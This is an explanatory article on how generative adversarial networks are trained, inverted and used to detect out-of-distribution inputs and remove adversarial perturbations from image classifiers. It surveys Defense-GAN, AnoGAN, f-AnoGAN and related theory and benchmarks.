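# Generative adversarial networks for detecting unfamiliar inputs and removing adversarial perturbations

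## What does a generative adversarial network learn from its training data?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other until one of them can produce samples that resemble a given collection of data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design, which people have mostly used to make pictures. A GAN can also help defend a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, if both have trained on the same images. For each new image, a search looks for the closest image the GAN can produce. If the two are far apart, the new image is probably unlike the training data. The classifier can also receive the GAN's version instead of the original, in the hope of removing an attacker's changes.

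Detecting unfamiliar inputs and removing adversarial perturbations both assume that the GAN has learnt what normal data look like. In theory a GAN learns this exactly, but in practice it learns only an approximation, and gaps in what it has learnt carry over into any detector or defence that relies on it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and altered inputs

A classifier gives a label to any input. For example, a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits, has ten outputs, one for each digit. It turns them into ten positive numbers that sum to one and reports the digit with the largest. Given a picture of a shoe, it still reports a digit, sometimes with a high score, because no output stands for "none of these". The picture is an out-of-distribution input, which means it does not come from the distribution that supplied the training data, and no digit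 is a correct label for it. Such inputs can occur without an attacker, for example when a camera is faulty.

An adversarial example starts from a legitimate image x that has a correct label. The attacker adds a small perturbation δ, chosen so that the classifier mislabels x + δ while a person still sees the same digit. Because a correct label exists, a defender may want to recover it as well as detect the attack. An adversarial example is also close to a real image by construction, whereas an out-of-distribution input can be very far from every training image. A method that detects shoes among digits may therefore miss altered digits.

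Attackers and defenders use a few norms to measure how small a perturbation δ is. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed. The perturbation budget ε is the largest value of the chosen norm that the attacker may use. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to change by a tenth of the full range, and the ℓ2 norm of such a change can reach 2.8. Readers therefore need both the norm and the budget to interpret a reported accuracy under attack.

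Three attacks recur in this literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), where J is the classifier's loss and y the correct label. This changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the result back within the allowed perturbation size. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f decreases as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer and c balances the two terms. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), an early proposal to protect classifiers with a GAN, reports that this attack often reduces an undefended classifier's accuracy to nearly 0%.

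All three attacks use gradients, so the attacker needs either the model or an imitation of it. Samangouei and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the classifier's architecture and weights and the details of any defence. In a stricter variant, the attacker also knows the defence's random seed. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the labels returned, but can use those labels to train a substitute model, attack the substitute, and then try the resulting images on the original classifier. In Samangouei and colleagues' tests, substitute attackers who started from 150 images cut the accuracy of undefended classifiers by up to 70%.

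### The game and its optimum

The generator G takes a latent code z, a short vector of random numbers usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and turns it into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the sample is real. Goodfellow and colleagues train both on one objective:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

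Here x is a real image, z is a random code and E means an average. The value is high when D scores real images near 1 and generated images near 0. Training adjusts D to raise the value and G to lower it.

In practice, training alternates between the two networks. Each round draws a batch of real images and a batch of codes, computes the gradient of V and updates the discriminator's weights to increase V. It then draws fresh codes and updates the generator's weights to decrease V, using gradients passed back from D's output into G. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per generator step, because training D to completion every time would take a lot of computation and would overfit on a finite dataset. They also changed the generator's loss. Early in training, D scores the crude samples near zero, so log(1 − D(G(z))) goes flat and G receives almost no gradient. Maximising log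 D(G(z)) instead keeps the same end point and gives much stronger gradients at the start.

What would a perfect outcome be? Write p_data for the distribution of real data and p_g for the distribution of generated samples. For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

Substituting this into the objective gives the generator a loss of −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g). The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The loss therefore has a single minimum, at p_g = p_data, where D returns ½ everywhere. This is a stronger condition than realism, because the generator must produce every kind of image in the data exactly as often as the real source does.

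The proof assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity, that D reaches its optimum at every step, and that each update changes p_g itself. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) keeps the last condition, stating that the game converges if both players can be updated "directly in function space". Real training changes network weights instead. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the objective is then non-convex in the generator's weights and non-concave in the discriminator's, and that the usual conditions for global convergence do not hold. The theorem therefore describes the target of training but does not guarantee that training reaches it.

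One difficulty has to do with the divergence itself. If p_data and p_g do not overlap at all, their Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 whether they sit side by side or miles apart, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve. Arjovsky and colleagues, in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), replaced it with the Wasserstein or earth-mover distance: the least cost of moving probability mass so as to turn one distribution into the other, where cost is mass times distance. For two single points a distance d apart this is simply d, and it shrinks steadily as they approach. The objective becomes

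min over G, max over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))],

with D now free to return any number but limited to 1-Lipschitz functions, meaning that its output may never change faster than its input does. Because D no longer classifies anything, the paper calls it a critic.

*Wasserstein GAN* enforced that limit by clipping every weight of the critic to a fixed interval, which it called "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". Its successor, *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), instead penalised the critic when the size of its gradient differed from one. Samangouei and colleagues built their defence on this version because it trained more stably. Its ideal optimum is again p_g = p_data, except perhaps on a set of zero volume.

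### What the generator can reach

The latent space is the set of all latent codes, and the generator's range is the set of all samples it can produce from them. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) uses codes of 64 numbers to generate colour images of 256×256 pixels, each of which contains 196,608 numbers. For any one class label, the range is therefore a surface of at most 64 dimensions in a space of 196,608 dimensions, so it has zero volume there.

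This would not work if real images were spread throughout pixel space. The manifold assumption is that real data lie on or near a thin, lower-dimensional region, the data manifold. The usual argument is that nearly every random setting of the pixels looks like static, while real photographs of, say, faces differ in a moderate number of ways, such as pose, lighting and expression. Generators give some indirect support. When Hyun and colleagues moved a latent code gradually from one point to another, the image changed smoothly and stayed natural throughout. But no theorem guarantees that the assumption holds, and the data manifold need not have 64 dimensions or be a single connected piece.

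If training reached the optimum, real images would lie on or very near the generator's range. Samangouei and colleagues cite a result showing that as p_g converges to p_data, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one goes to zero. They also expect adversarial examples to lie further from the range, but the result doesn't establish this because it only covers images drawn from p_data.

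A more direct way to spot an abnormal input would be to compute its probability under the model, but a GAN only provides a way to draw samples. Goodfellow and colleagues list the lack of an explicit p_g(x) among its main disadvantages. To compute the probability of a given image, one would have to find every latent code that G maps to it and work out how much G stretches or compresses the latent space around each. Even then, the density would rarely distinguish a real photograph from static. The range of G has no volume, so a real photograph almost always misses it by some fraction of a pixel value, and p_g assigns both the photograph and static a density of zero.

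In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues estimated the GAN's log-likelihood by placing a small Gaussian bump on each generated sample and scoring test images under the sum of the bumps. On MNIST, the GAN averaged 225, against 138 for a deep belief network, an older kind of generative model. They warned that such estimates vary a lot and work poorly in high dimensions.

The discriminator's output also has a problem in principle as a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. At the optimum, it is ½ on all real data, so it can't distinguish typical examples from atypical ones. Training also leaves the output unconstrained away from the real and generated data, where an unfamiliar input would fall, because its values there don't affect the objective. Detectors built on GANs therefore need other scores, most often the distance between an input and the closest generator output that a search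 can find.

### What early GANs left out

Such a score is unreliable if the generator cannot produce some normal inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of a "Helvetica scenario", now usually called mode collapse, in which the generator maps too many codes to the same output. Many authors use the term mode dropping when the generator leaves out whole kinds of data.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to estimate how many distinct images real GANs produce. An earlier analysis by Arora and colleagues had shown that a discriminator of limited size cannot guarantee variety. If it has n parameters, the objective can come within ε of its best value while the generator produces only on the order of n log n / ε² different images. The birthday paradox is that a group of 23 people has about an even chance of containing a shared birthday,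 although there are 365 possible days. In general, if a distribution holds N equally likely items, a sample of about √N will probably contain a repeat. Arora and Zhang drew batches of generated images, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and checked those pairs by eye for duplicates. If batches of size s usually contained a duplicate, the generator was producing about s² distinct images.

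DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN of the time, was trained on CelebA, a set of some 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Batches of about 400 of its generated faces contained a near-duplicate at least half the time, which suggests roughly 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. ALI, a variant that also trains an encoder, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests a million. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best GAN tested produced duplicates in batches of 500 aeroplanes but only 50 automobiles, and the latter suggests about 2,500 distinct cars. The duplicates did not closely match any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised their data. Diversity grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator, up to a plateau, much as the theory had suggested.

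Arora and Zhang acknowledge weaknesses in the test. A generator that put 10% of its probability on one image and spread the rest over billions would fail it, though they consider such unevenness a defect anyway. The test was inconclusive on bedroom photographs because the closest pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples. A more important limitation here is that the test assesses outputs from randomly drawn codes, whereas a defence searches the latent space and might find a good match at a code that random sampling rarely selects.

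*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) is more relevant to defenders. The researchers compared how much area each object class covered in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, using a segmentation network that labels each pixel with one of 336 classes. They summarised the difference as a single distance, where lower is better. For images of bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for the improved Wasserstein GAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, the newest of the three. Defense-GAN used the type of GAN that scored worst here, but on far simpler images.

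A Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches systematically produced too few people, cars and fences. To examine single images, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing these objects and searched for the nearest image the generator could make. Searching over the whole generator failed on networks this deep, so they searched over the inputs to its later layers, which can produce any image the full generator can. The reconstructions kept the church but left the person out, filling the space with a continuation of the scene rather than a blurred or distorted figure. This is strong evidence, but not quite proof, that the generator cannot produce the missing person, because an imperfect search can miss an image that does exist. The result also agrees with the pixel counts. In a detector, a person at the church door therefore shows up as reconstruction error, despite being entirely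 normal in the training data.

### Where quality and coverage stand now

GANs have improved a good deal since. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trace mode dropping to the original loss. That loss trains D only to separate real from generated samples, so if a single boundary is enough to separate them, G can lower its loss by moving all its samples just across that boundary at one spot. Their model, R3GAN, scores each generated sample relative to a real one, which in effect keeps a boundary near every real sample. It also penalises steep gradients of D on both real and generated data, because training diverged without both penalties. They tested the loss on StackedMNIST, whose images combine three digits into 1,000 equally common types. With the same penalties, the original loss recovered 693 types and the new one recovered all 1,000. StyleGAN2,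 a standard GAN from 2020, recovers 940.

Results on photographs are harder to interpret because they depend on the metric. The most common is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images inside a pretrained classifier. FID combines quality and variety, and *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a model can score well on it despite mode collapse. Recall measures variety alone. It is the share of real images that fall inside the neighbourhood of some generated image, with distances measured between a network's internal features. The table gives both metrics for ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 kinds of object, at 256×256 pixels. The figures come from Hyun and colleagues, whose GAN is called GAT, from *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026), and from the comparison in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026).

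| Generator | Kind | Network passes per image | FID (lower is better) | Recall (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 1 | 2.30 | 0.53 |
| GAT-XL/2 | GAN | 1 | 2.18 | 0.57 |
| Drifting L/2 | one-step, not a GAN | 1 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| DiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 500 | 2.27 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 | flow, a relative of diffusion | 500 | 2.06 | 0.59 |

BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN of 2019, had a recall of 0.28, so the variety of GAN samples has roughly doubled since then and now matches that of a well-known diffusion model. But the state of the art has also advanced, and the best one-step generator in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action*, which is not a GAN, reaches an FID of 1.05.

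High recall can also hide many-to-one collapse, in which large regions of latent space lead to nearly the same output. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, trained small GANs on points arranged in a ring. One with a standard gradient penalty scored 0.95 on recall, but by a stricter measure only 37% of the real points had a generated point close by, because of this collapse. Adding a loss term that makes each sample traceable to its own latent code raised the figure to 84%. R3GAN showed the same clumping on their two-dimensional test data, though this is weak evidence of how it behaves on photographs.

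For photographs, two recent comparisons seem to disagree about whether GANs cover as much of the real data as diffusion models do. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports that StyleGAN-XL covers 96% of real ImageNet images and the diffusion model ADM covers 89%. *CADMA* (2026) reports an average coverage of 0.53 for three GANs from 2019 to 2023 and 0.71 for six diffusion models. Much of the disagreement comes from how coverage is measured. The usual score counts a real image as covered if any generated image lies nearby, so one generated image can cover many real ones. *CADMA* instead pairs real and generated images one to one. If its unpaired but covered images are added back, the averages rise to about 0.74 and 0.85, and StyleGAN-XL and ADM score almost the same.

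The looser count arguably suits a defender better, because a search needs only one good match for each input. Even on that count, GANs left about a quarter of real images with no generated neighbour among 25,000 samples, although a search through the latent space might find matches that sampling missed. Both scores compare images by their features in a network, whereas most of the defences compute distance in pixels. Two images that the network treats as neighbours can differ in their pixels by far more than an attacker is allowed to change. Better coverage also doesn't by itself make a match easy to find. R3GAN got its results by stripping down StyleGAN2, and Huang and colleagues caution that it now "lacks dedicated features for easy image inversion", which is the search for a latent code that reproduces a given image.

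## How is the latent code for a given input found?

A generator only runs forwards, from a latent code z to an image G(z). Inversion has to work backwards from a given image x, and the usual way to pose the problem is as a minimisation:

z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖²

The latent code z* for an input x is the z that minimises the sum of squared pixel differences between x and the generator's output G(z). This minimum is the reconstruction error, and G(z*) is the projection of x. No formula gives z* for a deep generator, so in practice a program either searches for it or trains another network to estimate it.

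### Searching by gradient descent

Samangouei and colleagues search. Their program draws a random code, generates an image from it, and changes the code a little in the direction that reduces the error:

z ← z − η · 2J(z)ᵀ(G(z) − x)

Here η is the step size and J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of each pixel with respect to each number in the code. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the generator, whose weights stay fixed. The program takes L steps from each of R random codes and keeps the resulting code with the lowest error. Most of the tests used L = 200 and R = 10, or 2,000 updates for each image.

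Restarts are needed because the problem is non-convex. Squared distance is convex in pixel space, but G maps the latent space onto a curved surface. Suppose the range of G were a horseshoe-shaped curve and x lay beside the tip of its left arm. A search that starts on the right arm would move to the point on that arm closest to x and stop, because any small move along the curve would increase the distance. The search stops wherever J(z)ᵀ(G(z) − x) = 0, which means the remaining difference is perpendicular to the surface. The nearest point satisfies this condition, but so do other local minima, such as the one on the right arm.

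Samangouei and colleagues reconstructed unaltered MNIST digits with 100 steps per start and gave the results to a classifier trained on ordinary images. Its accuracy was 64% with one start, 92% with five and 98% with twenty. If every start had the same independent chance of success on every digit, five starts should have given over 99%, so some digits are probably hard to reach from almost any starting point. With ten starts, accuracy rose from 91% at 25 steps to 99.7% at 1,600, although on attacked images too many steps begin to reproduce the perturbation.

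The search finds only an approximate projection of the input onto the generator's range. It can overestimate the input's distance from the range but can't underestimate it, because whatever it returns is a real output of the generator. A small reconstruction error therefore proves that a close match exists, but a large one may only mean that the search got stuck. A detector that relies on this error can then raise a false alarm on an ordinary input.

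### What theory guarantees

Most of the theory concerns generators built from ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a. Such a generator is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so its range consists of flat pieces, potentially one for each pattern of active units. Given the right pattern, one could find the code by solving linear equations. Finding the pattern is hard because the number of patterns can grow exponentially.

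*Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (Lei, Jalal and colleagues, 2019) shows that a single layer is easy to invert when some code z reproduces x exactly. Each positive output xᵢ gives an equation, wᵢ·z + bᵢ = xᵢ, and each zero output gives an inequality, wᵢ·z + bᵢ ≤ 0. Linear programming solves this system in polynomial time. This approach can fail with more layers, because a zero output shows only that the unit's input was not positive. A layer can therefore have infinitely many valid inputs, and linear programming doesn't determine which of them the previous layer could have produced. For a four-layer network, the paper proves that even deciding whether any code gives exactly x is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

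The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a network. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) gives a version that is easy to follow. Each number in the code stands for a variable that is true (+1) or false (−1). Each unit in the first layer checks one clause of the puzzle and outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The second layer adds these outputs, so a code that produces 0 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for inverting the network would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. Two further layers extend the argument to codes made of arbitrary real numbers.

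Duman Keles and Hegde use this construction to show that exact inversion takes essentially 2ⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the length of the code. The result assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve satisfiability problems. An approximate match would be enough for a defender, but under a weaker form of the conjecture, deciding whether the generator's range comes within a given Euclidean distance of x also takes exponential time. These bounds come from networks designed to be difficult, so trained generators may be much easier to invert.

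Positive results require assumptions about the generator's weights. *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk* (Hand and Voroninski, 2017) assumes that x is exactly G(z₀) for some code z₀, and that G is a ReLU network with random Gaussian weights, no bias terms, and layers that grow wider, with nᵢ ≥ c · nᵢ₋₁ · log nᵢ₋₁. With high probability, the squared error then has a downhill direction everywhere except in two small regions, one around z₀ and one around a negative multiple of z₀. Gradient descent can therefore get stuck only in those regions, but the theorem doesn't bound the number of steps it needs.

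Lei and colleagues also assume random weights but need each layer to be only 2.1 times as wide as the previous one. About half the units in a random layer are active, so a layer of that width supplies enough equations to determine its input uniquely. Their algorithm works backwards from the image, one layer at a time, and recovers the code in polynomial time. If noise changes each pixel by at most a small ε and each layer is at least five times as wide as the last, each number in the recovered code is off by at most (2/c)ᵈ · ε, where d is the number of layers and c is a constant of at most 2. For c = 1 and four layers, that is 16ε, and the bound doubles with every further layer. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) does not assume random weights. It treats inversion as a series of sparse-coding problems, where the task is to find a layer input with few non-zero values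 that explains the layer's output. Its algorithm outperformed gradient descent in tests.

The generators used in actual defences don't satisfy the conditions of the theorems by Hand and Voroninski or by Lei and colleagues. Training moves the weights far from random, and the layer sizes are also wrong. For example, Samangouei and colleagues' MNIST generator narrows from 4,096 units in its first layer to 784 output pixels, but the theorems require it to widen.

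Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, tried to cover trained generators. They prove linear convergence, meaning that the squared distance to the correct code shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, a step size within a certain window, and an input that the generator can reproduce exactly. Its main assumption is a local error bound:

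‖∇f(zₖ)‖ ≥ μ · ‖zₖ − z*‖

for every code zₖ that the search visits, where f is the squared error and μ is a positive constant that must be large enough compared with the curvature of f. Under this condition the gradient can vanish only at the correct code, so it assumes away the local minima that make inversion difficult.

Thaker and colleagues conjecture that the bound holds for trained GANs. They show that it follows from the random-weight conditions of earlier work, and they checked it on one-layer generators, including a non-random one with a two-number code. The benefit of restarts on MNIST suggests that the bound fails from many starting points there, although real digits also break the assumption that the generator can match the input exactly. Unfamiliar or attacked inputs usually break it too, because they lie outside the generator's range. Hand and Voroninski's theorem doesn't cover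 such inputs either, and Lei and colleagues allow only for small noise.

### Running time, and encoders that avoid the search

On one NVIDIA GeForce GTX TITAN X graphics card, Samangouei and colleagues' search with ten restarts took 0.17 seconds per MNIST image at 50 steps and about 0.68 seconds at 200. The time grows almost in proportion to the number of steps because each step needs the result of the one before. Restarts can run in parallel, so increasing the number of starts from one to twenty at 200 steps raised the time only from 0.54 to 0.83 seconds. Lei and colleagues say that gradient-based inversion of a single MNIST image takes several minutes on average. They probably meant a search that runs until it converges, whereas Samangouei and colleagues stop after a fixed number of steps.

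An encoder is a network E that predicts the code in a single pass. Its training data is easy to make with a generator G, by drawing codes z and generating the images G(z). E is then trained to recover z from G(z). *MambaStyle* (Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) trains its encoder on generated images in this way. Other encoders learn from real photographs x, with a loss that compares x with G(E(x)).

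An encoder that runs only once cannot correct a bad guess. ReStyle, an encoder for the StyleGAN family, runs several times and predicts a correction to the current code on each pass. Hybrid methods start a short gradient search from the encoder's guess. The survey *Image Inversion* (2025) describes these hybrids as an attempt to combine the speed of encoders with the precision of optimisation.

BiGAN and ALI train the encoder E together with the GAN. Their discriminator learns to distinguish pairs of a real image and the code E assigns to it from pairs of a random code and the image the generator G makes from it. If training reached its optimum, the two kinds of pair would be indistinguishable and E would invert G.

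Lopez and colleagues timed a range of methods on photographs of celebrities' faces, all with StyleGAN generators. The table shows five of them.

| Method | Approach | Seconds per image | Pixel error (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTI | search, then retuning of the generator | 124 | 0.008 |
| e4e | encoder, one pass | 0.034 | 0.047 |
| ReStyle | encoder, several passes | 0.138 | 0.028 |
| StyleFeatureEditor | encoder that also predicts feature maps | 0.070 | 0.002 |
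| MambaStyle | encoder that also predicts feature maps | 0.023 | 0.001 |

The fastest encoder is about 5,000 times faster than PTI and more accurate. However, PTI is not an ideal baseline for defenses because it adjusts the generator's weights to fit each image. A generator adjusted to fit an abnormal input may well learn to reproduce the abnormality.

Inverting a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, means recovering the noise that would produce a given image. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) timed several methods on an RTX A6000, a more recent card. The fastest took about 1.5 seconds, while the paper's own method, which is more accurate and includes 1,000 gradient steps, took 76 seconds.

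### More freedom in the latent space

The two most accurate encoders in the table do better partly because they predict more than an ordinary latent code. This practice began with StyleGAN. Its generator first uses a small mapping network to turn z, a vector of 512 numbers, into another vector w of the same length. The space of these w vectors is called W. Every layer of the main network receives w. The early layers use it to set large features such as pose, and the later layers use it to set fine detail.

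The extended space W+ lets each layer have its own vector. With 18 layers, a code in W+ has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers instead of 512. The best match in W+ is usually much better than the best match in W, and it can never be worse, because all 18 layers can still share one vector. For instance, a face with an unusual hairstyle can take its overall shape from one vector and its texture from another.

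But the extra images are less certain to look like real data. During training, StyleGAN's layers usually all receive the same vector and sometimes share two, so the discriminator never evaluates most of the combinations that W+ allows. Lopez and colleagues warn that a search can produce overfitted codes, which match the image but lie outside the distribution the generator learnt from. When someone edits a photograph, even a small change to such a code can give an unnatural picture. *Advancing Facial Stylization through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision* (2025) describes W+ as more expressive than W but less editable.

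Feature-space methods such as StyleFeatureEditor and MambaStyle also set the output of one of the generator's internal layers directly. In the extreme case, a generator with as many free inputs as pixels could reproduce any image, including static. The reconstruction error would then always be zero, and projection would change nothing. A defender needs good matches for normal inputs and bad ones for everything else, so a lower average error does not prove that a defence is better. *Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection* (2026) likewise notes that better reconstruction alone does not establish better detection.

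One compromise is to search W+ but penalise codes that are too far from the average code. *Localized Latent Editing for Dose-Response Modeling in Botulinum Toxin Injection Planning* (2026) does this for photographs of patients with severe facial asymmetry. The encoder was trained mostly on healthy faces and reconstructed these poorly, so the method refines its codes with 30 gradient steps in W+. The loss combines pixel differences, a perceptual distance, a measure of whether the person's identity is preserved, and a weak penalty on distance from the average code. The example also shows that encoders are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones a detector has to judge.

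Thaker and colleagues inverted a StyleGAN trained on CIFAR-10 by searching W+. Although they started from a random class, the search usually ended at an image of the correct class. They report this only as an observation, but it is encouraging evidence that the error surface of a modern generator can be easier to search than the worst-case theory suggests.

### Modelling the corruption during inversion

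Ordinary inversion treats every difference between G(z) and x as an error in the code. If x is a rotated face and the generator has only learnt upright ones, no code gives a good match, and the search settles on some upright face that happens to share a few pixels with x. Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2019), in *MimicGAN*, add a second, small network f̂ that learns to imitate the corruption. For a batch of images x₁, …, x_N they minimise

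Σⱼ ‖f̂(G(zⱼ)) − xⱼ‖₁

over the codes and the weights of f̂ together. A small additional term uses the discriminator to favour realistic images. The program alternates between 25 updates of f̂ and 25 updates of the codes, and the generator stays fixed throughout. If f̂ has learnt to rotate, G(zⱼ) is free to be the upright face. Ordinary inversion is the special case in which f̂ leaves its input unchanged.

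The design of f̂ determines which corruptions it can imitate. Anirudh and colleagues used a layer that can rotate, scale and shear the image, four convolutional layers for effects such as blur and colour shifts, and a mask for missing pixels. They compared MimicGAN with other methods on 100 held-out CelebA faces by measuring the distance from each projection to the uncorrupted face. BiGAN's encoder failed even when only a few pixels were missing. Plain gradient descent worked until about 40% were missing, and MimicGAN had lower error above that level. MimicGAN also did better on rotated, zoomed-in and zoomed-out faces, but took roughly twice as much computing time as plain descent.

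USPS handwritten digits differ from MNIST digits in scale and slant, and a nearest-neighbour classifier based on MNIST got 71% of the USPS digits right. When Anirudh and colleagues projected the USPS digits onto the range of an MNIST generator before classifying them, accuracy fell to 58% with plain descent but rose to 81% with MimicGAN. Plain projection can thus make classification less accurate for legitimate inputs that differ only slightly from the training data.

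MimicGAN's main practical limitation is that it needs several images with a similar corruption. From a single image, it can't separate the original's features from the corruption's, so f̂ overfits and the projection gets worse. Two images were enough to beat one of the competing methods on rotated faces, and eight to ten did about as well as a hundred. A camera with a shifted lens would easily supply images with a similar corruption. If an attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image, the corruptions differ, but Anirudh and colleagues hypothesise that f̂ can still learn an average perturbation from a few attacked images. On clean images, MimicGAN does slightly worse than plain descent because f̂ never learns to leave its input completely unchanged.

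## How can a GAN flag an input from outside the training distribution?

A GAN-based detector gives each input an anomaly score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Most of these detectors train on normal data alone, because abnormal examples are scarce and new ones may not resemble those already collected. An airport, for instance, can easily collect X-ray scans of harmless luggage, but not of hidden guns.

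### Scores and thresholds

Three quantities computed with a trained GAN may be higher for unfamiliar inputs. The reconstruction error is the difference between the input x and the closest match that a search or an encoder finds in the generator's range. The discriminator response is taken from the final output of D or from the activations of one of its inner layers. The latent distance is the distance between the code of the input and the code of its reconstruction, and computing both codes requires an encoder. Several detectors add two of these quantities together.

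Normal data are enough to set a threshold. Suppose a hospital keeps 1,000 healthy scans out of training, scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If it sets the threshold just above the 950th score, about 5% of future healthy scans will raise a false alarm, provided they come from the same source as the first thousand. But if one scan in 1,000 is abnormal, false alarms will outnumber true ones by about 50 to 1, even if the detector catches every abnormal scan. The hospital would also need abnormal examples to measure how many the detector catches.

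Most papers avoid choosing a threshold and report the AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal input gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it summarises all thresholds, including many that would be unusable because they cause too many false alarms.

### AnoGAN

In *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection*, Di Mattia, Galeone and colleagues (2019) credit AnoGAN, a 2017 system by Thomas Schlegl and colleagues, as the first to use a GAN this way. It was designed to find signs of eye disease without asking experts to label every lesion. The researchers trained a convolutional GAN on small patches of retinal scans from healthy people. The scans came from optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image the retina's layers in cross-section.

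To score a new patch x, AnoGAN searches the latent space for 500 gradient steps from a random code. The search minimises a weighted sum of two losses. The residual loss adds up the absolute differences between pixels:

L_R(z) = ‖x − G(z)‖₁

The other loss is a feature-matching loss. It passes both images through the discriminator as far as an inner layer f and compares the activations there:

L_D(z) = ‖f(x) − f(G(z))‖₁

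The anomaly score is the weighted sum at the last code the search reaches, z*:

A(x) = (1 − λ) · L_R(z*) + λ · L_D(z*), with λ = 0.1

The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 do not show how much each loss matters, because the two sums run over different numbers of entries on different scales.

If x contains a pocket of fluid, and the generator has only learnt to produce healthy tissue, the best match is a healthy patch that resembles x everywhere else. Subtracting one image from the other then leaves a large difference where the fluid is. AnoGAN also picked out hyperreflective foci, small bright spots in the scan. On the retinal patches it reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.73 for an adversarially trained autoencoder and 0.72 for the output of AnoGAN's own discriminator. A version that used the discriminator's output instead of the feature-matching loss during the search reached 0.88.

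AnoGAN's main drawback is that it must run a separate search for every new patch. Di Mattia and colleagues add that its GAN is trained without accounting for inversion, so training does not encourage the generator to be easy to search. They also find the score hard to interpret because it has no upper bound. Setting a threshold from healthy scans avoids this last problem, since it only requires that scores be comparable with one another.

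### Encoders in place of the search

AnoGAN's successors replace the search with an encoder E that maps images into the GAN's latent space. *f-AnoGAN* (Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues, 2019) first trains a Wasserstein GAN on healthy retinal scans, then trains the encoder separately. The score still combines the pixel difference with the difference in discriminator features. In the paper's tests, f-AnoGAN detected anomalies more accurately than the alternatives, and two retina experts could not tell its generated scans from real ones. The experts' verdict is good evidence that the generator makes realistic healthy tissue, but it doesn't show that the generator can make every kind of healthy tissue.

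Zenati, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, instead trained the encoder together with the GAN. Their method, EGBAD, uses a BiGAN, whose discriminator classifies pairs of an image and a code. EGBAD's score has the same form and weights as AnoGAN's, with G(E(x)) as the reconstruction. For the discriminator term, they tried the feature-matching loss and a loss based on D's final output that is high when D classifies the pair (x, E(x)) as fake. The feature-matching loss worked better on MNIST, and the output-based loss on KDD99, a dataset of computer network connections.

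On KDD99, EGBAD reached an F1 score of 0.937, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught). The EGBAD paper lists AnoGAN's F1 as 0.887, but this must be a mistake, because F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall, which is 0.854 for the paper's AnoGAN figures. EGBAD's real lead over AnoGAN may therefore be wider. EGBAD barely beat the best earlier method that didn't use a GAN, 0.9372 to 0.9369.

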